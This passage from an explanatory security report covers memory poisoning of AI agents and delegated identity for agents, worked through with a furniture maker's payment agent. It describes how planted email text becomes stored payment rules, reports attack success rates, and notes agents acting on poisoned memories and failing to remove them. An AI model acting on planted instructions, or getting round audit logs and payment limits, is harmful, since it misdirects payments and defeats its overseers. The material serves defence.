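A biased recommendation is harder to notice than a missing payment. If the furniture maker's purchasing assistant had stored a note that one timber merchant was the most reliable, it might favour that merchant for months without doing anything that looked like an error. The note would also appear to come from an employee, because the employee's click submitted the request.

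### What a memory policy decides

An agent's request to save a note should go through a policy check, like any other consequential tool call. In *Injection-Execution Dissociation* (2026), the agents saved the attacker's rule in all 2,520 attack runs, and none of the defences prevented this because none intercepted the call that saves a note. The furniture maker could let its agent propose notes but have an employee or a separate program decide which to keep.

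Agents that save less are also safer. Dash and colleagues compared OpenClaw with Hermes, another open-source agent, which saves information more readily and loads its memory at the start of every session. Attackers planted a false entry in memory in 34% of cases with OpenClaw and 67% with Hermes. Planted entries influenced a later session 17% of the time with OpenClaw and 65% with Hermes. Both agents used the same model, GPT-OSS-120B, so the difference came from their design. The rates may differ with other models.

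Bank details, spending limits and lists of approved suppliers belong in the company's records, where changes already need authorisation. The agent can look them up each time. Its memory could hold minor working notes, such as where a particular supplier prints the order number on its invoices. Fixed fields are safer than free text for these notes because a field that accepts only the position of the order number can't store a new payment rule.

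Procedures need stricter control than facts because they direct what the agent does. *Plant, Persist, Trigger* found stored skills more vulnerable overall than ordinary memory. An agent's list of scheduled tasks also needs this stricter control. The assistant that Xu and colleagues tested ran at regular intervals and carried out whatever it had put on its list, with nobody present.

Torres and colleagues propose scoring each candidate entry instead of banning whole categories. In one version of their defence, AM-Sentry, a model scores the entry's type t, from 1 for an instruction down to 0 for a fact, with contact information at 0.1. It also scores the origin o, from 1 for the user's statement to 0.2 for an untrusted email. A program calculates the risk as t × (1 − o) and rejects any entry with a risk of 0.6 or more. An instruction in an untrusted email has a risk of 1 × 0.8 = 0.8, so the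 program rejects it. A new contact detail from the same email has a risk of 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08, which is below the threshold.

A second formula requires the entry to be useful, but an essential detail passes that test even with the lowest trust score. A false bank account could therefore pass both tests if the model classed it as contact information or a fact. A stricter version uses seven questions, including whether the entry could change the agent's behaviour. It admitted 15% of the false entries on average with three of the models but 77% with a small Llama model. When Torres and colleagues added a screen on retrieved entries, fewer than 12% of attacks succeeded with the three stronger models, with little loss of usefulness. They did not test the defence against attackers who knew about it.

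Software outside the model should label every memory entry with its source document, sender, task and date, and carry those labels over to any summary the agent makes from it. Showing the labels to the model is not enough. When Xu and colleagues marked the whole memory as untrusted, agents saved fewer false entries but mostly kept acting on those already there. A policy check can use the labels more reliably, for example by refusing a payment that depends on a note from an email. FIDES applies this kind of check within a task. The labels can still mislead, since in Microsoft's example they would name the employee who clicked the button as the source of the planted recommendation.

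*Before It Persists* describes a further safeguard that separates observations from lasting beliefs. The system may store a claim as evidence, but treats it as a belief only if the claim has enough independent support and does not conflict with other information. Three emails from one fraudster should therefore count as one source. Confirmation from Hartley by phone, on a number already on file, would count as independent support.

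MINJA works because the attacker and the victim share a memory. If each customer's notes are in a separate store, a dishonest customer can mislead the agent only about that customer's own affairs. The software should choose the store based on the signed-in user's identity, not the model's output. The furniture maker should also keep customer service notes away from the agent that pays suppliers. Dong and colleagues point out that an attacker could still get into a separate store by taking over the victim's account.

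**When entries expire.** A company can set an expiry date based on how quickly the information goes out of date, such as 90 days for a supplier's invoice layout. Using an entry should not extend its life, because a false entry that the agent often uses would then never expire. For the same reason, a summary should keep the expiry date of its oldest source. Expiry gives little protection against an attacker who plants an entry just before the victim's request. It can increase the risk if it removes most of the genuine entries and the agent can still write new ones.

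An agent is a poor choice to review its own memory. Xu and colleagues told agents that they could inspect their memory and delete anything suspicious, but the agents did not correct or remove any entries. Microsoft advises people to look through their assistant's saved memories and delete any they do not recognise. In a company, the reviewer should be someone who knows the process and can see the source document next to the entry.

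Automatic checks can reduce the work. *A-MemGuard* (2025) compares the reasoning that several related memories lead to, to find one that disagrees, and stores lessons from past failures separately. It reports cutting attack success rates by more than 95%. *Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own* (2026), which proposes a rival defence, reports that the comparison fails when an attacker adds enough consistent forgeries to form a majority. Torres and colleagues add that the method does not suit factual memories, such as a single account number, because they have no reasoning to compare.

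Checking entries one at a time also has limits. *MemPoison* (2026) reports that defences that screen entries before saving them become much less effective against attacks more complex than a simple false entry, such as those that spread the harm over several entries. A reviewer should therefore read all the notes about a supplier together.

**How to restore an earlier state.** Deleting the original false note may not be enough, because the agent can copy its content into new notes. In the tuned attacks on A-MEM, Yang and colleagues found such copies in 63% of the cases where poisoned information came back. The company needs regular snapshots of the whole memory so that it can restore one from before the attack and add back the genuine notes made since.

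Vectorize's *How to Prevent AI Memory Poisoning* describes a standalone tool for this, OWASP Agent Memory Guard, released in mid-2026. The tool screens what the agent reads and writes, uses fingerprints to detect tampering and can restore earlier snapshots. Fingerprints can't detect an entry that was already false when the agent saved it. Restoring memory also doesn't recover a payment or correct a supplier's record, so staff have to find and reverse those effects separately.

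### Why the audit log must be separate

Staff can choose the right snapshot only if they know when the false entry arrived. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, describes a document that corrupts an agent's memory and affects an unrelated session weeks later, with nothing unusual to detect at either point. An investigator who looked only at the April payment to Hartley would see an agent using its notes normally, so the log has to connect that payment to the email in March.

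This log has to be separate from the agent's memory, because an agent merges, shortens and deletes its notes as part of its normal work, and the log has to preserve the earlier versions. For each saved note, it should record the exact text, the source and the task, and for each later task, it should record which notes the agent read and which tools it called.

The harness or another program should write the log with its own credentials, and the agent should be unable to change or delete it. Otherwise a misled agent could remove the evidence of what it did, or fail to record it. The agent should also not read the log as a source of knowledge. The log contains the fraudster's original words, so reading it could bring back a claim that staff had removed from memory.

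Suppose the furniture maker discovers the false account number in June. The log shows that the agent saved it on 12 March, read it during six later tasks and once gave it to an employee. Staff can restore the snapshot from 11 March, check those six tasks and ask the employee what they did with the number.

### Starting clean or keeping guarded memory

Some of these controls are unnecessary if the agent starts every task without notes from earlier ones. A false statement in an email can then mislead the agent only while it handles that email, unless the agent or an employee copies the statement into another system. The company also has no notes to review or set to expire.

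Supporters of guarded memory reply that an agent without memory repeats its mistakes and has to work out the same things again. *MemGuard* (2026) offers some evidence that well-kept memory improves agents' performance. It attaches a reliability record to each stored experience, gives doubtful experiences less weight and retires those that are out of date or contradictory. Agents did better with MemGuard than with ReasoningBank, an earlier memory method, on every model and benchmark tested. The gain was 5.3 to 7.9 percentage points on WebArena, a benchmark of website tasks, and 2.4 to 3.5 points on command-line and programming tasks.

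These figures compare two kinds of memory, so they do not show how much an agent gains over one with no memory. Experience also helps more on these tasks than on routine invoices. And MemGuard evaluates stored experience by how well earlier tasks went, so it could miss a false fact supplied by an outsider, such as a wrong account number, if the agent completed the task smoothly.

Memory may save money, but how much depends on the process. Torres and colleagues explain that long contexts make agents slower and more expensive, and that memory lets an agent retrieve only the details it needs. That could save a lot for an assistant that would otherwise reread months of correspondence. An accounts-payable agent needs only one invoice, one order and one supplier's record, so its context is already short. Guarding memory also adds expense, since the strictest version of AM-Sentry can call a model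 twice for each candidate entry, and people have to review some of the results.

The furniture maker would therefore do best to have the agent start each payment with no memory of earlier ones. If the agent keeps misreading Hartley's invoices, an employee can add a line to a short set of notes that the agent can read but not change. Guarded memory is easier to justify for the agent that answers customers, who may not want to explain the same broken chair repeatedly. A false note in one customer's separate memory could still lead to a wrong refund, so the company should cap refunds regardless of what the agent remembers.

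## Whose authority an agent should act with

When the furniture maker's agent requests a payment to Hartley Timber, the payment system has to determine whose request it is. The agent might be using a clerk's login, its own account, or permission the clerk gave it for this one invoice. Permission for a single invoice is the safest choice for payments, because it limits the agent most tightly and the log records both the clerk and the agent. It also takes the most work to set up, and existing standards cover most, but not all, of what a company needs.

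### Three ways to give an agent authority

The quickest way to give an agent access is for an employee to give it their password, or to run it on a computer where they are already signed in. This works with any software built for people, and the agent cannot do anything the employee could not. NIST's *Back to the Future* says that many developers prefer to run agents on their own computers for convenience. But the agent has all of the employee's access, and other systems cannot distinguish between the two. If a clerk's account pays the wrong supplier, nobody can tell from the log whether the clerk or the agent did it. NIST considers this especially serious for financial transactions, where a company may have to prove who authorised what.

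The company could instead give the agent an ordinary service account, which is an account for a program. IT departments have run these for decades. A service account suits work that starts without a person, such as processing invoices that arrive overnight, and it keeps working when an employee leaves. But when several people use the same agent, they may be able to use its access to get things their own accounts don't allow. This is called the confused deputy problem, and it can happen without hidden instructions. Goel describes an assistant that can read source code across a whole company. A developer with no right to see one project can ask the assistant for that project's code, and the assistant will fetch it with its own access. An intruder who takes over any developer's account can do the same.

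Under the third arrangement, the agent has its own identity with very few permissions, and a person delegates limited authority to it for each task. Users cannot exceed their own permissions by going through the agent, and the agent receives only some of those permissions. Goel also lists three drawbacks: the company has to run a token management system, narrow permissions can complicate the work, and the agent is less independent than one with a permanent account.

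| Arrangement | Whom the payment log names | The most a misled agent can do | How the company stops it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clerk's login | The clerk | Anything the clerk can do | Lock the clerk's account, which also stops the clerk's work |
| Service account | The agent | Anything the account can do, whoever is asking | Disable the account, which stops all the agent's work |
| Own identity with delegated authority | Both | Whatever its current tokens permit | Cancel one token, or the agent's identity |

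*Agentic Identity and Access Management* (2026), from CoSAI, an industry coalition on AI security, distinguishes agents that run from start to finish without a user from those that act for one. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025) points out that a single agent can switch between the two. The furniture maker could let its agent read the mailbox and draft entries on the agent's own authority, but require a clerk's authority for each payment.

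### How a person delegates authority

Two existing technologies do most of the work. OAuth is a widely used standard that lets a person give one program access to another service without handing over a password. SPIFFE, the Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone, gives each running program an identity that other programs can check. Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*, explain how to combine them. In the furniture maker's case, the process would run as follows:

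1. **The agent gets an identity.** When the agent starts, a separate system checks what software it is running and where. If the checks succeed, that system issues a credential that contains the agent's SPIFFE identifier and soon expires. The agent's software holds a matching private key.
2. **The clerk approves the access.** The clerk signs in to an authorisation server, which is a program that issues tokens, and approves the agent's request there. The server sends the agent a code.
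3. **The agent collects a token.** It proves its identity to the server with its own credential and exchanges the code for an access token. It never handles the clerk's password.
4. **The harness uses the token.** When the model asks for a payment, the harness attaches the token and sends the request.
5. **The payment system checks the request.** It reads the names, permissions and expiry time in the token, then pays or refuses.

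Kasselman and colleagues say that the model must never have access to the credentials. Instructions hidden in an invoice then cannot make it reveal the credentials. They may still make it request a payment that the token allows, so the token's permissions must also be narrow.

The token identifies the clerk in one field and the agent in another. A related standard, OAuth Token Exchange, lets a program swap one token for another, for instance to use another service. The software company Diagrid explains that this standard distinguishes impersonation from delegation. An impersonation token names only the clerk, as though the clerk had made the request. A delegation token also names the agent, in a field called `act`, short for actor.

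The clerk's own token can also list the agents that may act for the clerk. According to Oleria's *On-behalf-of identity at machine speed*, the authorisation server will not issue a delegation token to any agent not on the list.

Kasselman and colleagues require more than a click on "approve" in the agent's own window. The authorisation server must turn the click into a formal grant of permission, for example by sending a notification to the clerk's phone. This fits the rule that approval requests should come from a system the agent does not control. They acknowledge that the standard they suggest for such notifications is not well suited to cases where an agent needs confirmation partway through a task.

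### One payment from start to finish

Suppose a clerk may pay up to £10,000 and the company has set the agent's limit at £5,000. The task is to pay one invoice from Hartley Timber, a listed supplier, for £3,200. The agent should be able to do only what all three limits allow:

permitted action = clerk's authority ∩ agent's authority ∩ task

The symbol ∩ means the part that they have in common. For the amount, this is the smallest of £10,000, £5,000 and £3,200. In simplified form, the token might contain:

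```
person:    accounts clerk
agent:     payables agent
action:    schedule one payment
invoice:   Hartley Timber, order 4471
account:   the one in the supplier's record
amount:    3,200.00 GBP
expires:   in 10 minutes
```

The payment system would then treat the agent's requests like this:

| What the agent requests | Result |
|---|---|
| £3,200 to Hartley's recorded account | Paid |
| £4,800 to Hartley's recorded account | Refused, although it is below the agent's limit |
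| £3,200 to an account number from an email | Refused |
| The same £3,200 again | Refused, provided the system records which tokens the agent has used |
| £3,200 for wood that never arrived | Paid, unless another check catches it |

The arrangements differ greatly in how much a misled agent could lose. If it made ten payments before anyone noticed, the loss could reach £100,000 with the clerk's login and £50,000 with a service account limited to £5,000 a payment. With this token, the agent could make only one payment, of £3,200 to Hartley.

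That protection depends on where the token's figures come from. If the agent copied them from the invoice, whoever wrote the invoice could choose the limit. A fixed program should instead take the figures from the purchase order and the supplier's record, and show them to the clerk.

Asking the clerk to authorise every invoice could also lead them to approve invoices out of habit. South expects people to face thousands of requests as agents multiply, and notes that approving flexible agents in advance conflicts with least privilege. A reasonable compromise for accounts payable would be for the clerk to give standing authority for small invoices that match an order, and for a fixed program to issue a separate narrow token for each one. The agent would still hold permission for only one payment at a time.

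Standards support some of this. Ordinary OAuth permissions are broad labels, such as one that lets a program send email to anyone. The Rich Authorization Requests extension can add details such as an amount and a recipient. Another proposal, transaction tokens, ties permission to a single transaction as it passes between the small programs inside a service, so someone who found a token in a log could not reuse it with a larger amount.

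These formats do not define what the details mean. Surapani and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to book the cheapest flight to Tokyo for at most $1,500, and the agent finds one for $847. An amount limit can block a charge of $2,000, but the review found no standard way to express that the user's request justifies the $847 charge, or to withdraw the authority if the user cancels midway. The furniture maker and its payment system supplier would have to agree on the fields in the furniture maker's token.

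### Authority that shrinks along a chain of agents

An agent may pass part of its work to another agent. If the payables agent asks a delivery agent whether Hartley's wood has arrived, the delivery agent needs to read one delivery record but doesn't need the power to pay anyone. Each agent should pass on no more authority than it received, a rule that security engineers call attenuation. Here the clerk's £10,000 authority shrinks to one payment of £3,200 for the payables agent. The delivery agent gets only permission to look up order 4471, and the payables agent must have that permission itself to pass it on.

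Surapani and colleagues describe what can happen without this rule. A user asks an agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox. One message contains a payment request, which the agent passes to a finance agent without mentioning that the user authorised only reading. The finance agent has a valid credential for the payment tool, so the payment goes through. If the first agent could have passed on nothing beyond its permission to read, the payment tool would have refused the request.

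Oleria explains that when a request passes through several agents, their `act` fields nest inside one another, so the token records the whole chain. But this record does not enforce the rule, because every agent in it could still have full access. Surapani and colleagues found that ordinary OAuth tokens do not ensure that authority shrinks along the chain.

Other kinds of token, including macaroons and Biscuit tokens, let a holder add restrictions before passing the token on, such as a time limit or a single recipient. Anything a holder adds to a Biscuit token can only narrow its permissions, and the service that receives the token can check this. Macaroons are already in operational use, but proposals to adapt such tokens to chains of agents are at an early stage.

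Some commercial platforms do not yet work this way. According to Surapani and colleagues, when one agent calls another in Amazon's Bedrock Agents, it uses the permissions of its service role and does not pass on a narrower version of what the user delegated. The company can still limit the role, but the same limit applies to every task.

### Whether agents need a new kind of identity

Kasselman and colleagues argue that agents do not need new identity schemes. An agent is a workload, meaning a running program, that repeatedly calls a model and some tools. It needs an identifier, a credential and permissions, and companies already have standard ways to give a program all three. Developers who invent their own schemes risk repeating old work and producing systems that cannot communicate with each other. South also argues against proprietary identity systems, because each would have its own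 weaknesses and require programmers to build a separate connection.

NIST supports this position by pointing out that shared passwords, permanent keys and excessive access caused security failures long before there were agents. The remedies are well known, and a new kind of identity would not fix poor practices such as keeping passwords in a text file.

The opposing argument is that an agent's behaviour is harder to predict from its name than an ordinary program's. Surapani and colleagues point out that a conventional service account runs a stable program, whereas what an agent can do changes whenever someone adds a tool. In their example, a company approves an agent to read a calendar, and the agent later gains access to email or payments. Its identity and code have not changed, but the earlier approval no longer matches what it can do. They therefore want the identity record to list the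 agent's tools, its owner and the person it is acting for, and the company to review the record when the tools change.

A company can keep all of that information in a record attached to an ordinary workload identity, so it does not need a new kind of identity. Existing standards lack a common way to describe the task, and Kasselman and colleagues leave this out of their proposal. They expect the agent to work out in a planning step what access its task needs, but do not specify how. In that step, a model's misunderstanding or an attacker's text could make the agent request more access than the task needs, so the company still needs a fixed rule or a person to limit what the agent may request.

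South identifies other gaps in existing standards. OAuth works well when one company controls the agent and its tools and the user is present. It may not be enough when an agent works across several companies, keeps running long after the user has left, or serves a team whose members have different permissions. For instance, an agent in a shared chat channel might answer one person's question with information that another person in the channel has no right to see. The furniture maker's agent works inside one company on short tasks, so an ordinary workload identity should be enough.

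### Permanent keys and stolen tokens

Many agents still connect to their tools with static API keys. An API key is a string of characters that gives access to a service, and a static key stays the same until someone replaces it. The service accepts the key from anyone who has it, so the key does not prove which agent is calling. According to NIST, companies often leave these keys unprotected in configuration files and logs. Kasselman and colleagues consider static keys unsuitable for agents.

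In an analysis cited by IAMDevBox, Astrix Security found that 53% of more than 5,200 open-source MCP servers relied on static API keys and only 8.5% used OAuth. Astrix sells protection for such credentials, so it gains from showing that they are poorly managed. It also counted published servers, including some that few companies may use, so the figures do not measure what share of business agents have permanent keys.

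An attacker who steals an AI product's credentials can use its access without misleading its model. In August 2025, attackers used stolen OAuth tokens from Drift, Salesloft's AI chat product, to copy data from Drift customers' Salesforce accounts. Google's threat intelligence team reported that the thefts lasted from 8 August to at least 18 August, and that the attackers searched the data for more passwords and keys. More than 700 organisations may have been affected. Drift had legitimate permission to read the records, and Salesforce accepted the tokens because they were valid. Salesloft and Salesforce cut off the access on 20 August by revoking all of Drift's tokens.

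In April 2026 Vercel, which hosts websites and applications, traced a break-in to Context.ai, a small AI company whose product a Vercel employee used. The attacker went through Context.ai to take over the employee's Google work account, and from there reached some of Vercel's internal systems. Context.ai said the employee had given its product broad permissions over that account. Those permissions were close to a full login, so a weakness at Context.ai also exposed Vercel.

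The theft of about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in October 2026 also involved an AI tool, which the attackers hijacked after months of preparation. The Record reported in November that the FBI blamed North Korea. The security executive Ori Segal told The Jerusalem Post that the tool was Binance's own and was the only new element in the attack. These facts do not establish what authority the tool held, so they are weak evidence of how much of the loss a narrower identity would have prevented.

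Short-lived credentials would have helped most in the Drift case. A token that expires after an hour is little use in a ten-day theft unless the attacker can also renew it. The company can also tie each token to a private key, so that a thief who finds the token in a log cannot use it alone. An intruder who controls the computer where the agent runs may be able to use both the token and the key, so the token's permissions also need to be narrow.

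### What official and industry documents ask for

The joint guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners has the most specific requirements. Developers should make each agent a distinct principal, an entity with its own identity and permissions, and give it its own keys or certificates. The company should keep a registry of its agents, regularly compare it with the agents that are running, and refuse access to any agent or key not in the registry. For high-impact actions, the agent should receive a credential only when it needs one, and should prove its identity again before every privileged call. Agents should not be able to change their own privileges, or delegate authority without an expiry time and a record of who granted it.

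A registry helps only if staff use it. Surapani and colleagues warn about "shadow agents", which employees set up with their own logins or shared keys without telling the company. Slow approval procedures encourage this. Surapani and colleagues recommend making it easier to register an agent than to avoid registration. NIST similarly says that the secure option has to be the easy one for consumers.

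In the NIST concept paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) proposed a project to demonstrate how existing identity standards apply to agents. The paper consists mostly of questions, including whether an agent's identity should last or change with each task, how to set least privilege when nobody can fully predict what the agent will need, and how to connect its actions to a person's authorisation. The project would cover agents inside organisations and exclude those from untrusted outside sources. It is therefore relevant to the furniture maker's own agent, but not to a supplier's agent that contacts the furniture maker.

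The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to Galluzzo's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (2026). NIST's cybersecurity centre (NCCoE) has since published a summary of the responses and now accepts comments continuously, according to its *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*. Booth and colleagues promised that the final product would be a practice guide with working examples.

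South's paper, which the OpenID Foundation published in October 2025, recommends that developers replace impersonation with delegation. An agent should identify itself separately from the person it acts for and prove what authority that person gave it. The foundation develops sign-in standards for online services, so it has an interest in companies extending them to agents, but NIST reached the same conclusion from public comments.

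The proposal by Kasselman and colleagues is a draft at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards. No working group had adopted it by 16 August 2026, when Surapani and colleagues recorded its status. By 9 September, the workload identity working group had adopted the draft and replaced it with its own version. Adoption means the group will develop the text, which may still change a great deal. OAuth 2.1, which MCP's authorisation rules depend on, was also still a draft in August. A company can build on these documents now, but should expect to revise its system later.

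### What the September 2026 review found missing

Surapani and colleagues screened about 180 works on how agents receive and use authority, and kept 89. They derived seven requirements from these, then judged how well ten families of existing technology meet them.

| Requirement | What it means for a payment | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution | The company can trace the payment through every agent to a person | Each company can check only its own part of a chain |
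| Explicit delegation | The permission states the action, recipient, time limit and purpose | No shared vocabulary describes tasks |
| Shrinking authority | No agent passes on more than it received | A receiving company cannot verify that the authority shrank |
| Limits on combined use | Several permitted steps cannot add up to something the task did not allow | No technology enforces such a limit for a whole task |
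| Time limits | Permission ends when the task does | Tokens expire by the clock, even if the task has ended or changed |
| Enforcement at each call | A program outside the model can refuse the payment | No standard ensures that every call passes through one |
| Tamper-resistant records | Nobody can quietly alter the history of the payment | Companies cannot easily connect their separate logs |

Limits on combined use scored worst. Eight of the ten technology families had no coverage, and the other two had only partial coverage. Per-invoice tokens have the same weakness, so the payment system would still need to limit the total paid to each supplier.

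The review also applied its seven requirements to three typical systems. An MCP server with OAuth, used within one company, partly or substantially met five. So did Bedrock Agents, which scored higher on attribution and records but lower on explicit delegation. The third system, in which one company's agent passes work to another company's, did not even partly meet any of the requirements. It was an illustrative system that the reviewers assembled from published protocols because they had found no documented example.

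These ratings are informed judgements. Two of the reviewers made them separately and initially disagreed on nine of the 70. A rating of "none" means only that the 89 sources contained nothing suitable. Most of the evidence comes from systems within a single organisation.

In the review, attribution and enforcement are essential for a company with one agent, a fixed set of tools and no chain of agents, while records are important and the other requirements are improvements to make later. This is a good argument for starting with a service account if the agent only drafts entries. The account should belong to that agent alone, with short-lived credentials and tight limits. Delegation becomes worth the extra work when the agent starts to make payments, serve several people or pass tasks to other agents.

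### When a misled agent has a valid identity

The main objection to relying on identity is that it shows which agent made a request but not whether the agent had a good reason. In the joint guidance's hypothetical procurement scenario, a company checked an agent's broad permissions only once, when it installed the agent, and other agents came to trust whatever it produced. An intruder who broke into a minor tool could then change contracts and approve payments. Every action came from a trusted identity, so the logs looked normal and the company took longer to discover the intrusion.

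Stronger cryptography would not have revealed the fraud. Surapani and colleagues distinguish proof that a person's key signed a request from proof that the person intended the result. A token can show that a clerk delegated authority to the agent, but not that the clerk meant the agent to approve a particular fraudulent contract, because a model's decisions come between the delegation and the approval.

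Using identity to restrict the agent would still have reduced the loss. With a separate token for each task, the intruder could have misused only the permissions for the purchase in progress. For example, a token for one payment to a listed supplier would not have allowed the intruder to change a contract. Other systems would also have checked each request from the procurement agent instead of accepting it because they trusted the sender.

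A distinct identity also makes investigations easier. Kasselman and colleagues require each log entry to record the agent, the person it acted for, the action, the resource, the decision and an identifier linking related events. If the company discovers one fraudulent payment, it can find everything else the agent did on the same task. With a shared login, staff would first have to work out which actions were the agent's. Staff cannot tell from the log why the agent acted as it did unless the company also records the documents and tool results the agent had read.

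The company can then cut off the agent without locking out the clerk or stopping other programs. Kasselman and colleagues require services to stop relying on saved decisions and tokens once they learn that the authority has been revoked. This matters in the procurement scenario, where several systems trusted the same agent and disabling its account in one might have left it active in the rest. Revocation does not recover money already sent, so it is most useful if the company also delays payments.
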